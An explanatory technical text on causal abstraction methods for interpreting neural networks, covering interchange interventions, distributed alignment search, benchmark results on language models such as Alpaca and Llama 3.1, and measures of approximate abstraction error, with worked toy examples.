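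They first offer this only as a necessary condition, for two reasons. First, some philosophers hold that a system implements a computation only if its internal states also represent the right things, and the principle leaves room for this requirement. Second, the freedom in choosing an alignment map lets a network meet the condition for an algorithm that many people would deny it implements. The circuit with the idle variable, for example, meets the condition for the pair-equality algorithm. The problem is much more general than this example, since a theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task meets the condition for any algorithm that solves that task.

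Later in the paper they lean towards treating the condition as sufficient, at least for explaining a single, precisely defined behaviour. An algorithm that meets it correctly predicts what would happen if its variables had other values, and identifies changes to the system that would produce those values. On a widely held view of causal explanation, which they share, it is hard to see what else an explanation would need.

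However, people usually want an explanation to cover cases they have not observed. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who solves the pair task with shapes and faces and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the pair-equality algorithm, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces, because she only has to treat the two directions as the values of A₃ and A₄. This prediction assumes that her way of comparing faces also works on arrows, which depends on how she implements the algorithm. An alignment map fitted to shapes and faces could meet the condition perfectly and still be useless for predicting what she does with arrows.

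## Testing the description by swapping internal states

The abstraction condition must hold for every allowed intervention, and a trained network allows too many to try them all. Checking the condition directly also requires a rule for translating activations into values of the algorithm's variables, which nobody has at the outset. Researchers therefore test a sample of interventions and avoid the translation by copying internal states from one run of the network into another.

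### Swapping one variable

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, while giving one internal variable the value it takes on another input, the source. To test an algorithm, a researcher does this to the algorithm and the network in parallel:

1. Choose a base input and a source input from the task.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of the variable under test. Then run the algorithm on the base, overwriting the variable with that value. The output is the prediction.
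3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that the hypothesis assigns to the variable. Then run the network on the base, overwriting those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the network's output equals the prediction.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs and report the share of pairs for which the outputs agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

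The change to h₃ and h₄ in the hand-built network was an interchange intervention. The base input was 1, 0, 1, 1, and the source input could have been 0, 0, 0, 1, which gives h₃ and h₄ the values 0 and 1. Nobody has to know that these values mean "the second pair differs" to run the test. The source input determines both the values swapped into the network and the value swapped into the algorithm, so the test also works when no one can interpret the activations.

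If a task has n possible inputs, there are n² pairs of base and source, and

IIA = (number of pairs with equal outputs) / n²

A test can also swap several variables at once, each from its own source. With n possible inputs and k variables, there are nᵏ⁺¹ combinations of inputs. The pair task has sixteen inputs, which gives 256 combinations for one variable and 4,096 for two, and a computer can run them all in a moment. For a network that reads text, researchers can only run a sample, and the result depends on how they draw it.

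A network can agree with the algorithm on some swaps even if the description is wrong. In the pair task, a random source leaves B₁ unchanged half the time, so a network that ignores the swapped neurons still scores 50 per cent. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore reported success only for pairs in which the swap changed the output. But swaps that should change nothing are also informative, because they can reveal that the chosen neurons carry something else as well.

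### What a perfect score leaves open

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. This is too strong, because the test leaves out most interventions and usually compares only outputs.

A swap inserts only values that some input produces, which is partly an advantage because the network can reach each of them by itself. But the hand-built network stops matching the algorithm when h₁ and h₂ are both 3, and no interchange intervention with objects coded as 0 and 1 would reveal that. A similar gap would matter in a weather network. If all the sources come from past weather, the test never inserts a humidity above the highest on record, so even a perfect score would not show how the network handles one.

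Swaps can still produce states that no input would create, because they combine part of the network's state on the source input with the rest of its state on the base input. When a swap fails, the proposed algorithm may be wrong, or the unusual combination may have caused the failure.

The abstraction condition requires the whole translated state to match, including intermediate variables, whereas IIA compares only outputs. Suppose someone gives the pair-equality algorithm an extra variable, E, which counts the 1s among the four objects but affects nothing else. If they assign E to a neuron that has no influence on the output, swapping its value changes neither the network's answer nor the algorithm's. The IIA for E is then 100 per cent, even if the neuron doesn't encode the count. Comparing intermediate values would expose the mistake, but researchers would need the translation rule that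 swapping let them do without.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the same swaps differently. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe both tests in terms of causal abstraction, but the tests sometimes give different results.

In causal scrubbing, the researcher copies activations only from sources that give the algorithm's variable the value it already has on the base, and never intervenes on the algorithm. To test whether h₃ and h₄ hold B₂, for example, they take an input whose second pair differs and insert the values of h₃ and h₄ from another such input. If the hypothesis is right, this should not affect the network's performance. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant may come from any input. The researcher can also send different values of the same neuron along different paths to the output, and so can mix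 more sources in one run than in an ordinary interchange intervention.

A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. One example is the hypothesis that each of the four neurons h₁ to h₄ stores all four objects, and that the final step computes the answer from the copy in h₁. In fact, h₁ holds only the amount by which the first object exceeds the second. The hypothesis still passes because a permitted source must agree with the base on everything the neurons supposedly store. The only permitted source is therefore the base itself, and swapping a state with itself changes nothing.

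Interchange interventions reject the hypothesis. Take the base 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source 0, 0, 1, 0. After a swap of h₁, the false algorithm uses the source's objects and answers no, because only their first pair matches. In the network, the swap changes h₁ from 1 to 0, so all four neurons are at zero and the network answers yes. Anyone who uses causal scrubbing therefore has to check how many real swaps a hypothesis allowed, as well as whether it passed.

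### Why swapping single neurons may fail

The network that mixed its inputs a and b matched its algorithm only after a change of coordinates. In a case like that, every test that swaps whole neurons may fail. Suppose that p and q are each 1 or −1, and that a network has to say whether they have the same sign. Its two hidden neurons hold

h = ((p + q)/√2, (p − q)/√2)

The network answers "same" if the first neuron is further from zero than the second, and "different" otherwise. This is always correct, because on every input one of the two neurons is zero. The proposed algorithm stores p and q separately and then compares their signs.

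Take the base (1, 1) and the source (−1, −1). If the algorithm receives p from the source and keeps q from the base, it compares −1 with 1 and answers "different". The table shows what the network does.

| Swap | Hidden neurons afterwards | Values of p and q they encode | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | −√2, 0 | −1, −1 | same | different |
| Second neuron | √2, 0 | 1, 1 | same | different |
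| p in new coordinates | 0, −√2 | −1, 1 | different | different |

Swapping the first neuron changes the signs of p and q together, and swapping the second has no effect because it is zero for both inputs. Swapping both copies the source's entire state, and the network again answers "same", so no grouping of the neurons makes the description pass the test.

The last row uses new coordinates, p and q. p is the sum of the two neurons' values divided by √2, and q is the first value minus the second, divided by √2. One can then swap p and leave q alone, as with u and v earlier.

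Over all sixteen pairs of base and source, swapping either neuron alone gives the algorithm's answer eight times, an IIA of 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. (Some swaps leave both neurons equally far from zero, a state no input produces, but the count is eight whichever answer the network gives to a tie.) Swapping p in the new coordinates gives the algorithm's answer all sixteen times. The network is the same throughout, so a low IIA may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong coordinates.

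### Learning the coordinates

The right coordinates are easy to work out for two neurons with a known formula. For trained networks, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the coordinates. The alignment map in DAS is an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the network's state and may also reflect it. R preserves lengths and angles, and it loses no information because its transpose Rᵀ (R with its rows and columns exchanged) reverses it. The conversion between h and p, q in the two-neuron network is one example of such a map.

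DAS works as follows:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer of the network, and decides how many of the new coordinates each variable gets. Any coordinates left over form the unmapped remainder.
2. The program starts with some orthogonal matrix R. It runs the network on a base and a source, converts both states to the new coordinates, copies the coordinates of the chosen variable from the source to the base, converts back with Rᵀ, and lets the network finish.
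3. It computes a loss from the result: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network now gives to the algorithm's answer. The loss is near zero if the network is almost certain of that answer and large if the network considers it unlikely.
4. It adjusts R slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over many pairs. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that the program did not use to adjust R.

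If S is the matrix that keeps a variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I is the matrix that changes nothing, the state after the swap is

h′ = Rᵀ[S R h(source) + (I − S) R h(base)]

The program minimises a loss instead of maximising IIA directly because IIA depends only on how many answers are right. A small change in R usually leaves that number unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero and can't be used to improve R.

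The same kind of loss can also train the network itself. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network this way to try to give it the causal structure of a chosen algorithm. DAS trains only the matrix, so a good result is meant to reveal structure that the network already had.

The held-out test in step 5 matters because R can be very flexible. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates, a common size for one layer's state in a language model, has about 8.4 million independent angles. With too few pairs, a program could find a rotation that works only for those pairs.

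*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) presents DAS with a general invertible function in place of the matrix, and describes the unmapped remainder of the state as functionally irrelevant activity. A standard DAS test doesn't check whether the remainder is irrelevant, because it always leaves the remainder at its base value. In some successful cases it can't be irrelevant. For example, if an algorithm includes only one of two quantities that a task requires, the network has to hold the other one somewhere.

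### The pair task in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first used DAS on the pair task. They represented each object by a list of random numbers and trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples. The network answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects that were not in its training data.

The experiment compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The first, the pair-equality algorithm, has a variable for whether each pair matches. The second has a variable only for whether the first pair matches. The third stores only the identity of the first object and computes the rest in the last step. For a network with sixteen neurons in each layer, DAS found the pair-equality algorithm in the first layer with an IIA of 0.88 when each variable had one coordinate, 0.97 with two, and 1.00 with eight. Two variables with eight coordinates each use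 all sixteen, so the perfect score leaves no part of the layer unmapped. The algorithm that stores the first object never scored above 0.55 in any layer or network size.

The match was much poorer without the rotation. A search that assigned the variables to blocks of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and replacing the learned rotation with the closest match between variables and individual neurons gave 0.73. The match was also poorer in the second layer, where DAS reached at most 0.67 for pair equality, presumably because the network had already begun to merge the two comparisons into an answer.

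These scores come from the training pairs, and each is the best of three runs. However, the program could hardly have memorised the pairs, because a rotation of sixteen coordinates has only 120 independent angles and the program fitted them to 640,000 pairs. As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the task. DAS could raise the IIA in networks with far more hidden neurons than the sixteen input numbers, but not in small networks. They took this as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but it also shows that the search can exploit random structure when the network is large enough.

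A perfect IIA for a variable does not establish that the network has computed it. The same team trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". If both sentences contain a negation, the implication runs the other way. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the relation between the two words and another for the negation, and DAS found a perfect match for it in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. The team then applied a further rotation to split the coordinates for the word relation, and found that they consisted almost entirely of two records, one for each word (IIA up to 0.98). At that layer BERT had apparently stored the words, from which a later step could work out the relation.

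The equivalent split failed for the pair task. The coordinates for "the first pair matches" did not contain a separate record of the first object, and IIA stayed at about 0.5. That network had replaced the two objects with the relation between them. This difference could matter a great deal for a theory-like algorithm. Pressure and temperature together determine density, so a network that stores the two side by side might pass a swap test for density without having calculated it.

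### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to use the method on a large general-purpose model, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights that can follow written instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. Alpaca made too many mistakes when the two limits were very close together or very far apart, so the researchers kept them between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, where it answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly.

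A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds a list of activations for each token. In Alpaca, each list has 4,096 numbers. Trying every possible number of coordinates for each variable would have taken too long, so the team developed Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number along with the rotation. It starts with soft boundaries, which let a coordinate belong partly to a variable, and gradually sharpens them until each coordinate belongs either fully or not at all.

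They tested four algorithms, each of which would answer every question correctly. The table gives the highest IIA for each algorithm at any token and layer, and the approximate score when a random rotation replaces the learned one.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables tested | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
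| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the two limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | Both limits, stored as one unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The boundary algorithms did much better than the other two, with IIA about as high as Alpaca's accuracy. Because the algorithms never make mistakes and Alpaca does, Alpaca's accuracy largely limits the IIA, though a swap can occasionally push the model towards an answer it would otherwise have missed. The successful alignments appeared around the tenth of 32 layers at a token shortly after the price, and in later layers at the final token, just before the answer. Each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the coordinates.

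The transfer tests are better evidence than the scores on the original inputs, because an alignment fitted to one set of inputs may not work for others. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the left-boundary algorithm using only the limits 5.49 and 8.49, then used it unchanged with the limits 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.94 for the original limits and 0.95 for the new ones. For the algorithm with both boundaries, IIA was still 0.83 after they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also after they changed the required answers from yes and no to true and false.

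A control with random weights shows why transfer tests are necessary. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 on an untrained model with Alpaca's architecture, even though the model could not do the task. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66, so the search had found a way to push the model towards yes or no without distinguishing between cases. The IIA fell to zero on every transfer test.

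Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the task by implementing an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables. Their comparison favours the boundary checks over the midpoint or the bracket as a unit, but it could only rank the algorithms they had thought of. They say that even an IIA of 100 per cent would show only that a causal structure is correct, not that it is the only correct one, and that a failed search would not prove a structure absent.

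### Later results on a common benchmark

Until 2025, most teams chose their own tasks and measures, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, provides common tasks and measures. One of its two tracks tests how well a method locates a given variable of a given algorithm inside a language model. Developers fit their alignments on public training data and submit them to be tested on a private set. The benchmark leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong, so task errors do not limit IIA as they did for Alpaca. The models are small by current standards, with at most eight billion weights.

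The benchmark fixes the pairs of inputs because they determine which hypotheses a test can distinguish. One task asks for the colour of an object and offers four answers, each labelled with a letter. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up its letter. Suppose the answers in the base are labelled A to D and the last is right, while those in the source are labelled P, K, S and T and the second is right. Swapping the position should produce B, the second letter in the base's list. Swapping the letter should produce K. If both lists used A to D, both swaps should produce B, and the test could not distinguish the two variables.

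Another task uses questions about cities, such as which continent Paris is in. Swapping the continent should change the answer to that question but not the answer to a question about the country. Half the base inputs are therefore questions about the swapped fact, and half are about another fact.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1, the largest of the models. Each cell contains the IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

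| Method | Position of the answer, colour questions | Position of the answer, school science questions | Continent of a city | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
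| Entire state | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Developers construct both without reference to any algorithm, and the benchmark then uses training to select which features to swap. DAS constructs its coordinates for the variable being tested, so Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that it performed better. They were more surprised that autoencoder features, which many researchers use in the hope of finding a model's natural units, generally did no better than plain neurons.

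A high score can also be trivial. When the test was for the letter of the right answer, swapping the entire state scored 100 per cent in the best layer of Llama 3.1 on both multiple-choice tasks. Near the end of the computation, the state at the last token determines the model's output, so copying all of it copies the source's answer. The score therefore shows that the state contains the answer, but not how the model reached it.

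Apart from trivial cases of this kind, only one variable in one model reached a perfect score. In the half-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, DAS scored 100 per cent in the best layer for the position of the answer to the colour questions, though swapping the entire state scored 99 per cent on the same task. For two-digit addition, no method found more than weak evidence of a variable for carrying the one. The methods only partly separated the facts about cities, perhaps in part because the proposed algorithm treats country and continent as independent, although the country determines the continent.

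All these scores count exact agreement between outputs, which suits letters and words. But a numerical output, such as a weather network's humidity forecast, can't be expected to match a prediction to the last decimal place. When the algorithm predicts a number, the benchmark uses the average squared difference instead.

An open competition later in 2025 received two new methods for locating variables, both from one team and both extending DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one method adds a simple non-linear function after the rotation, while the other also trains with a small additional network. In Llama 3.1, the simpler method raised the best-layer IIA from 83 to 89 per cent for a city's continent and from 64 to 79 per cent for its country, and the more complex one did about as well. Arad and colleagues call for further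 controls, because a very flexible map may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

All these methods follow what *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls a what-then-where strategy, in which someone proposes an algorithm and a program then searches the network for it. This strategy can't be used when nobody has an algorithm to propose. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, give the example of a network that predicts how proteins fold. They aim to learn the high-level algorithm from measurements of the low-level variables alone.

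Saulus and colleagues assume that low-level variables influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. If 100 neurons all influence another 100, a complete diagram needs 10,000 arrows, but a single factor between the two groups reduces this to 200. The factors become the variables of the high-level algorithm, and Saulus and colleagues prove that this algorithm is a causal abstraction of the low-level system. They also prove that one can recover the factors, up to simple changes in labeling or encoding, if each factor has at least one low-level variable that influences only that factor and at least one that only that factor influences. Whether trained networks meet these conditions is an empirical question.

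This approach would avoid a drawback of testing for a theory-like algorithm with DAS, which adjusts its coordinates until the proposed algorithm fits as well as possible. If a search that wasn't given a proposed algorithm returned the variables of a known theory, the match would be harder to attribute to the search. So far, Saulus and colleagues have tested the method on simulated systems whose high-level model they knew, and have examined its results for one network that does arithmetic.

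## Measuring an approximate match

Exact abstraction fails if the algorithm wrongly predicts the network's behavior under even one intervention in a million, just as it fails if every prediction is wrong. With trained networks, there are nearly always some wrong predictions, so researchers use approximate abstraction, which measures how closely the algorithm matches the network over a chosen set or distribution of interventions.

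### Three choices behind one number

The abstraction condition requires the network's translated state, τ(Run(L_i)), to equal the algorithm's state, Run(H_ω(i)), for every allowed intervention i. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern allow the two to differ and take the largest distance between them:

worst-case error = maximum of d(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))) over all allowed i

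The function d can be any distance that suits the algorithm's variables. If a network follows the humidity rule with a worst-case error of 0.2 grams, no allowed intervention makes it depart from the rule by more than 0.2 grams.

The expected error is the average of the same distances. Calculating it requires a probability distribution P over the interventions, which determines how much each one counts:

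expected error = average of d(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))) for i drawn from P

The average error can never exceed the maximum, but it can be far smaller if the interventions that cause large errors are rare.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a more general definition, which leaves three choices to the person who measures the match:

- a function that scores how similar, or how far apart, the two states are
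- a probability distribution over the allowed interventions
- a statistic, such as the average, that turns all the scores into one number

If the number is better than a chosen cutoff, the algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction at that level.

One example compares a model that adds whole numbers with a simpler one that adds only multiples of ten. The translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which translates to 40, but the simple model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The two differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, and otherwise they agree. Since 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits add up to ten or more, the expected error is 4.5, while the worst-case error is 10. Neither figure depends on the size of the sum. An error of 10 matters much more when the answer should be 40 than when it should be 40,000,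 so someone who cares about relative error would need a different distance measure.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one particular choice of score, interventions and statistic. The score is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 if they don't, the interventions are swaps between inputs, and the statistic is the average. If every source is the same input as its base, the swaps change nothing, and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two outputs match.

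### A fault that ordinary inputs cannot reveal

The hand-built network for the pair task shows how much depends on these choices. It matches the pair-equality algorithm exactly when the objects are coded as 0 and 1. Suppose that the objects can now be any real numbers. Let a be the size of the difference between the first two objects, and b the size of the difference between the last two. The network's output is then

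y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and its answer is no if y is positive. When a is the larger of the two, the expression in brackets equals 0.01a − 1.99b. If both pairs differ, the right answer is yes, but the network answers no whenever 1.99b is less than 0.01a, which means whenever b is less than 1/199 of a. The same happens with a and b reversed. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.003, for example, y is about 0.002 and the answer is wrong. The network makes no other mistakes. If only the first pair differs, b is 0 and y is 0.01a, so the answer is no, as it should be. If both pairs match, y is 0 and the answer is yes.

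Suppose that both pairs differ, and that a and b are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a given a, the chance that b is below a/199 is a/199, which averages 1/398. The reverse case, where a is below b/199, is equally likely, so the answers disagree with a probability of 1/199, or about 0.5 per cent. If d is 0 when the answers agree and 1 when they don't, the expected error is about 0.005 and the worst-case error is 1.

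Other ranges of a and b lead to very different results for the same network:

| Sizes of the two differences | Expected error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0.1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Between 0.0001 and 1, with each factor of ten equally likely | 0.18 | 1 |

In the first row, the smaller difference is always at least a tenth of the larger, so the match is exact. The other two rows have the same worst-case error, although mistakes are 36 times as common in the last row. The worst-case error therefore depends on which interventions someone allows, and the expected error also depends on how often each one occurs.

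A limited set of objects also makes an exact match possible for the larger version of this network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used three shapes, which give 81 inputs. They report confirming the match in code for the 6,561 pairs of base and source and for the 531,441 combinations of one base with two sources. Adding a fourth shape almost identical to one of the three could break the match.

The fault can also be invisible in the network's ordinary behaviour. Suppose that whenever both pairs differ in the available data, they differ by the same amount. Then a equals b, y is 0, and the network answers every question correctly, however many examples of this kind are tested. An interchange intervention can expose the fault because it combines a from one input with b from another. If both differences are 0.8 in the base and 0.003 in the source, swapping h₃ and h₄ produces the combination that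 the network gets wrong. If the differences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 0.5 per cent of such swaps fail, so the network has 100 per cent accuracy but 99.5 per cent IIA. Whether the fault matters depends on whether later inputs will have unequal differences, which cannot be determined from the old data.

A slightly different algorithm describes this network without exceptions. It answers no if the smaller difference is less than 1/199 of the larger, and yes otherwise. The number 199 comes from the weight of 0.99, not from the task. We can find this algorithm because the network has a short formula, just as the modeller could calculate the spurious mixing K that the grid adds to the humidity rule. Nobody has such a formula for a trained network with billions of weights, so researchers have to estimate the error from samples.

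### How errors add up along a chain

A theory-like algorithm may involve more than one step of abstraction. For example, a network might approximately carry out a numerical method that approximately solves a differential equation. Someone who has measured both errors will want to know how far the network can be from the equation.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021) report that Rubenstein and colleagues proved that if one model exactly transforms into a second, and the second into a third, then the first exactly transforms into the third. Rischel and Weichwald argue that a good measure of error should also be compositional, so that the errors of the separate steps set an upper limit on the error of the whole chain.

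Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, prove a result of this kind for an expected error that they call the causal abstraction error (CAE). For three models A, B and C, from the most detailed to the simplest,

CAE(A, C) ≤ CAE(A, B) + CAE(B, C)

The proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. For deterministic models, this distance is 0 if the states are equal and 1 if they are not. If the chain fails for some intervention, at least one of its two steps has failed. So if the network departs from the method in 2 per cent of interventions and the method from the equation in 3 per cent, the network departs from the equation in at most 5 per cent. When the first match is exact, the error of the chain equals the error of the second step.

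The bound holds only if the tests of the two steps use compatible interventions. Suppose engineers compare a weather network with a numerical method mostly in calm air, where the two agree, and then compare the method with the equation mostly in storms. The sum of the two errors doesn't limit the network's error in storms, because the engineers have barely tested how well the network follows the method there.

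The type of distance matters too. Translation can enlarge a small error if the distance measures how far apart two states are. For example, rounding down to multiples of ten turns 19.9 and 20.1 into 10 and 20, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 10. Total variation avoids this because translating equal states by the same rule cannot make them unequal. Méloux and colleagues also point out that the simple sum fails for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions.

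### Finding where a match holds

An IIA of 80 per cent can mean that the algorithm fails at random on a fifth of all swaps, or that it works perfectly for one type of input and badly for another. The second case is more useful if someone can tell the two types of input apart in advance.

In *Combining causal models for more accurate abstractions of neural networks* (2025), Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Atticus Geiger combine several simple algorithms, each of which describes the network on some of the inputs. They leave an input unexplained if no algorithm fits it well enough, so demanding a higher IIA usually means explaining fewer inputs. The number of algorithms also has to stay small, because a combination with one algorithm for every input would be no more informative than a list of answers.

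Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start from a single algorithm and sort the inputs by how well it fits:

1. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. They find the best available alignment between the algorithm and the network, for example with DAS.
3. They draw a graph in which each input is a point. A line joins two inputs if swapping each of the algorithm's variables gives the predicted answer in both directions, with either input as the base. A search program then looks for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of all possible lines are present.
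4. They train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This tests whether the division holds for inputs that played no part in the search.

The graph records pairs because a failure can depend on the combination of two inputs rather than on either one alone. In the pair network, swaps among inputs whose differences all lie between 0.01 and 1 always succeed, since no difference is less than 1/199 of another. The same is true of inputs whose differences lie between 0.0001 and 0.01. But a swap between the two groups can fail, even if the network answers every input in both groups correctly.

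In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2 a list of ten facts, such as who filled a cup with beer, and asked about one of them. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the relevant fact in the list and then reads the answer from that position. This description worked well for facts near the beginning or end and badly for those in the middle. An earlier team had found this division by checking each position, and the sorting recovered it automatically. The graph contained only 24 per cent of all possible lines. When a rule accepted only questions about the first three facts and the last one, the selected inputs had an IIA of 90 per cent and 81 per cent of the possible lines. The second figure is lower because each line requires both swaps to succeed. Inputs selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features had higher figures, 98 per cent for IIA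 and 97 per cent for lines.

Sorting can also help correct an algorithm. Li and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 to evaluate "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is true or false. At one place in the network, DAS matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. Sorting produced one group in which "o₁ and o₂" was always false, so the answer was o₃, and another in which "o₁ and o₂" was always true. This suggested that the network had not yet computed the answer at that place and that the algorithm needed a separate variable for "o₁ and o₂". Repeating the procedure for that variable separated o₁ from o₂. The result favours this way of computing the answer over "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which gives the same outputs.

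However, a high score within a group can be trivial. If "o₁ and o₂" is true for every input in a group, the final answer is also true for every input, so a correct swap should change nothing. Li and colleagues' experiment on where Llama 3.1 represents the language of a city has the same problem. The IIA was only 14.3 per cent overall but around 98 per cent in two groups, one made up almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking ones. Replacing English with English should not change the answer, so these scores mainly show that the swap does no damage. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment does not represent language in general. The result for Gemma 2 is stronger because the well-matched group includes questions about four positions, so many of its swaps change the answer.

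Someone still has to propose the task and the first algorithm for this method, and Li and colleagues have mostly tried it on algorithms with a single intermediate variable. They expect that large, well-matched groups may be hard to find when several variables interact.

### Testing the unmapped remainder

An algorithm can match the network on every swap of its variables and still leave out something that affects the output. Standard interchange interventions keep the parts of the network that aren't mapped to those variables at their base values, so they don't test what would happen if those parts changed independently.

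Méloux and colleagues built a small system to show the problem. The algorithm copies its input to an intermediate variable M and then copies M to the output. The detailed system also copies its input to M, but it has two unmapped variables, r and s, and it outputs 1 if M is 1 or if exactly one of r and s is 1. As long as r and s are both 0, they don't affect the output, and the algorithm predicts it correctly. If r is changed to 1 and s stays at 0, the output is 1 whatever the value of M.

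A trained network could contain a similar route. Suppose engineers test a weather network only over the ocean, and one of the network's unmapped coordinates records whether the surface is land or water. That coordinate never changes during the test, so the humidity rule may get a perfect score while the engineers still don't know whether the network follows it over land.

The obvious test is to intervene on the algorithm's variables as usual, overwrite the remainder with random values, and compare the network's translated output with the algorithm's prediction. The algorithm has no variable for the remainder, so its prediction stays the same, and any change in the translated output counts as an error.

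This test should not overwrite every unmapped neuron, because some of them help carry out the algorithm. In the hand-built pair network, the second hidden layer corresponds to no variable of the algorithm, but the output depends entirely on it. Its four neurons carry the effects of B₁ and B₂ to the output, so overwriting them with random values would ruin a network that matches the algorithm exactly. A fair test has to let these neurons respond normally and overwrite only those that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues make this distinction by hand, classing some unmapped variables as internal and leaving them out of the test. The distinction is harder to make in a language model, where the rest of a layer's state may contain the words that the model needs for its next step.

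Some methods assume that the rest of the network is irrelevant. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They create variants of each network by changing components that seem to play no part in its behaviour, and they assume that every variant still uses the original's algorithm. They then test whether the internal states of the two networks and their variants can be told apart. If one of the changed components does matter, a variant may no longer use the original's algorithm, and the comparison would not be a reliable test of whether the two networks share one.

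### Checking the measures against known answers

Researchers rarely know which algorithm a trained network carries out, so they can't easily check whether a measure is right. Méloux and colleagues therefore tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with accepted high-level descriptions. One pairs the simulated particles of a gas with a gas law. Others pair moving particles with the heat equation, individual predators and prey with the equations for their populations, and the transistors of a 1970s processor with its logic gates. For each system, the team wrote the translation by hand and also made false versions of the description or the system. They scaled the measures from 0 (no error) to 1 (the greatest error), and counted a measure as good if it scored at most 0.10 on correct descriptions and at least 0.15 on false ones.

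Measures that compared only outputs, sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states did not reliably separate the two. Measures based on causal abstraction did best overall. Méloux and colleagues then built six faults that are hard or impossible to detect from ordinary runs and compared each measure's scores on the correct and faulty versions over 100 runs. The table shows which faults each measure detected.

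| Fault | IIA | CAE without remainder test | CAE with remainder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped food supply changes the number of prey | No | No | Yes |
| Two unmapped variables open a second route to the output | No | No | Yes |
| The intermediate value is wrong, but the next step compensates | No | Yes | Yes |
| The algorithm adds a link from the intermediate variable to the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
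| The algorithm is wrong only for an intermediate value that no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The algorithm omits the link from the intermediate variable to the output | No | Yes | Yes |

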